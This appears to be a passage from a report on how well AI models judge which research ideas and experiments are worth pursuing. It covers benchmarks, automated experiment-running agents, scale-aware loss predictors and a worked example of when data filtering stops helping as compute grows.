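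Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, but with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

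The experts were better at telling whether an improvement was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored differences smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. Most of the stronger AI submissions combined known techniques, and none of the 540 that the team classified contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the human submissions.

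In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the task, the experiment's description and earlier results in the same run. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores. Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures.

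At the speed of the DeepSeek and Meta training runs, 40 H100-hours is about $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Every attempt has the same budget, so the results can't show whether a model would choose different experiments with a thousand times as much compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also added TasteVal's trend to an existing forecast, and the median arrival of superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that judgment improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on one chip.

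### Judging proposals by what people think or publish

It's harder to score the choice of a research direction, because the outcome may take years. *TASTE*, a test from Anthropic by Baig, Joren and Benton, uses expert preferences instead. It consists of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, selected because one researcher strongly preferred one of the two. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. Leading models agreed 41% to 60% of the time, and only the best, Fable 5, was clearly above chance, though narrowly. When the prompt included examples of earlier preferences, models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

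Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, compared models' choices with the next steps that 19 machine learning papers recommended. Eight models chose the recommended direction on 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. A choice counted only if the model repeated it after the options were swapped, so random answers would have scored 25%.

Proposals can also be judged against later publications. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let models search papers published through 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers from 2026. The proposals' citations matched those of the human papers about 26% as well as the human papers' citations matched one another. For ideas, the figure was 18%. The proposals shared problems and motivations with the human papers much more often than they shared concrete methods.

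In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on proposals reconstructed from 2024 papers, then scored new proposals by their resemblance to papers from 2025. Training raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 63.0 to 69.7. Experts made 60 comparisons between a proposal from the model and one derived from a published paper. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 and the paper-derived one in 25, with ten ties. A coding agent implemented two of the model's proposals, and one of them, a new way of prompting, improved accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 4.17%.

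Matching next year's papers is a fair test of forecasting but a doubtful way to teach a model which ideas are worth reviving, because researchers publish what they could test with the compute they had. In 2019, a model rewarded for matching the next year's papers would probably have learned to propose variants of BERT. However, expert reviewers in the study by Zhong and colleagues gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so few of those proposals were likely to be neglected opportunities.

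### Learning by running experiments

A system can avoid relying on opinions and publications by testing its own ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built software that turns a model's ideas into code and runs the code. The two tasks were to pretrain a 124-million-parameter language model as quickly as possible and to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter model for mathematics.

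The first method was a search in which each round built on the results of earlier ones. Within ten rounds, it cut the pretraining time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes and raised mathematics accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best human entries reached 2.1 minutes and 68.8%.

The second method used the results as a reward for training a 30-billion-parameter model to propose better ideas. This improved the model's average idea but not its best one. On the pretraining task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the first 128 ideas and 119 of 128 by the end. Code that failed to run earned no reward, so simple changes were the safest choice. This kind of training would also discourage an idea like method B, which does worse than the alternative in small models but better in large ones. Si and colleagues did not test whether their best ideas work at larger scale, and suggest making that part of the goal.

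Fortune (2026) reports a small test of whether changes found on one model also help a larger one. Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model and found 20 changes that made the model train faster. The same changes sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the two models had depths of 12 and 24. The project behind these models, nanochat, accepts contributions to its speed record only if they work at different depths.

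That check covered only the changes the agent kept, so we don't know how many of the roughly 680 others would have helped the larger model. Without that number, we can't judge whether the agent discards good ideas too early.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe an agent that spent ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours redesigning an image network, keeping a change only if it beat the current best. Some settings it accepted for a model with 5.8 million parameters were the wrong choice at 22 million. The dataset had also changed, so size may not be the cause. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the conditions behind each finding and rechecking the finding when those conditions change.

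Other studies have tested transfer to new tasks or to stronger AI models rather than to larger training runs. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), agents trained on automatically generated machine learning problems also improved on other benchmarks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used a relatively weak model to improve the software that directs a research agent. The improved software also helped two stronger models on one benchmark, but on a second benchmark the strongest model's gain was within one standard error.

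Because real experiments are slow, *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces them during training with a model that predicts their results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) also trains on predicted results and needs fewer real runs. Practice then takes much less compute, but if the predictor was trained only on small runs, the agent would learn more lessons from small runs, some of them wrong for large models.

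### A predictor that takes scale as an input

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, built a predictor whose inputs include model size $N$ and training tokens $D$, which together determine compute. They fine-tuned a small language model on the logs of 3,225 training runs. The predicted loss is

$$\hat{L} = L_{\text{Chinchilla}}(N, D) + f(N, D, \text{optimizer}, \text{learning rate}, \text{batch size}, \ldots)$$

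The first term is an ordinary scaling law. The second is a correction that the language model learns, and this correction can depend on how the settings interact with each other and with scale.

The predictor was trained only on runs of models with at most 430 million parameters. On larger models that used up to ten times as much compute as any of those runs, its error was still 20% to 40% lower than that of the scaling law alone. Many of the training logs came from the optimizer study in which Muon's lead over AdamW shrank as models grew, so the data include cases where scale may change how much a choice helps.

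The predictor can't yet judge a new idea. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it would work for an unfamiliar architecture or dataset without further training. The predictor identifies each run's source but has no description of the training data, so it can't estimate the effect of a new data filter. It also predicts a single loss, with no range of uncertainty. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' system accepts almost any idea described in words, but has no separate input for scale.

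### Recording conditions and testing predictions

A predictor that does both would need better records than most papers provide. For each comparison, researchers would have to report the size and design of both models, the training compute, the data and how many times each model trained on it, any base model, and the software. They would also have to report how many settings they tried for each method, because a small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two datasets. The record should include failures, and distinguish ideas that were tested properly and lost from ideas whose code crashed.

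The prediction should be a curve that gives the idea's compute-equivalent gain at each level of compute, with a range around it. A verdict of "works" or "fails" leaves out the trend, which might show an idea that does poorly at low compute catching up as compute grows.

A test of such a predictor should use results from later and larger experiments than those it learned from. Wen and colleagues split their examples by date, and Zhang and colleagues split theirs by model size. A random split would put old and new results in both the training and test sets, making the task too easy.

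In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 models on 12 collections of dated questions. The most recent year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. These results suggest that dates matter and support testing predictors on later dates, but the study measured how models handle newer material and didn't address the effect of compute.

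### Should we filter the data?

In an example task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use in their test, an agent must select 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text to train a model with 33.5 million parameters. By the $6ND$ rule, one training run takes about $10^{17}$ FLOP. An agent that practised on such tasks would probably learn to filter heavily, which suits small models. The agent would need a different answer for a larger model trained on the same text many times.

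Suppose a developer uses a better predictor to decide whether to apply the RefinedWeb filter. The input would describe the model, the number of training tokens, the tuning, the text used to measure loss, the raw text, and how much of that raw text passes the filter. The output would include the compute $C^*$ at which unfiltered text becomes the better choice, and the chance that the filter helps at the planned compute $C$.

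In Mohri and colleagues' filtering experiments with a billion-parameter model, the reported numbers of passes imply a crossover at about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for a pool of 670 million tokens, $4 \times 10^{19}$ for 2 billion, and $6 \times 10^{20}$ for 10 billion. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP for 5 billion tokens, or six passes through the raw text.

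If the uncertainty in $\log_{10} C^*$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that the filter helps is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\log_{10} C^* - \log_{10} C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The table assumes $\sigma = 0.3$, a factor of 2, for the interpolated crossover. For the full 240 trillion tokens, it uses the published extrapolation of $10^{30}$ FLOP and assumes $\sigma = 2$, a factor of 100. Both values of $\sigma$ are invented, and a real predictor would have to learn them from its past errors.

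| Raw text | Planned training | Compute (FLOP) | Estimated crossover (FLOP) | Chance that the filter helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 2 passes | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 94% |
| 5 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters, 20 passes | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 4% |
| 240 trillion tokens | about the scale of Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $10^{30}$ | 95% |
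| 240 trillion tokens | 200 times that scale | $10^{29}$ | $10^{30}$ | 69% |

The 94% and the 95% are close but rest on very different evidence. The 94% is based on experiments that used the same size of model with both smaller and larger pools, while the 95% is for a run with nearly a million times as much compute as the largest of the three measured crossovers. The output should therefore also report how far the question is from the nearest recorded experiment.

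The predictor could also output the conditions for retesting the filter. With 5 billion tokens of raw text, the estimated chance that the filter helps falls to 84% at three passes. A team planning more than three passes could run a new comparison instead of relying on the filter's earlier success. A much larger pool, a different filter or a new kind of model would also be a reason to retest, even if the compute budget stayed the same.

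### Why the data are hard to get

Large experiments take too much compute to supply most of the examples from which a model learns research judgment. In the pretraining task that Si and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, the model proposed 128 ideas per round for 68 rounds, which meant about 8,700 training runs. A billion-parameter model is still small, but training that many of them at $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP each, as in the DataDecide study, would take about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base.

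Even a large collection of published results can be misleading if most failures are missing. Suppose 100 teams try an idea and it works for ten of them. If nine of the ten successes and nine of the 90 failures are published, the published success rate is 50%, while the true rate is 10%. Automated research could help, because agents can log every attempt with little extra effort. Si and colleagues have released their records of ideas and results. But their coding agent couldn't implement some promising ideas, so a good idea can look like a failure even in a complete log.

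Compute and date have also risen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the two have a correlation of $r$ in the data, a standard regression that estimates both effects has standard errors

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

times as large as it would if they were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, the errors are 3.2 times as large, and at 0.99 they are 7 times as large. More results from the largest run of each year would not help much. It would help more to run current methods at small scale and old methods at large scale. Patel and Han did something similar when they combined old and new training recipes with old and new datasets, but the data for that comparison came from much smaller runs than today's largest.

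Even a complete record stops at the largest run anyone has done. Two curves can fit every recorded result and still give different predictions for the next hundredfold increase in compute, as happened when Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a Transformer's normalisation layers. The successful test by Zhang and colleagues covered a tenfold increase, whereas the estimated compute for Grok 4 is ten million times TasteVal's budget.
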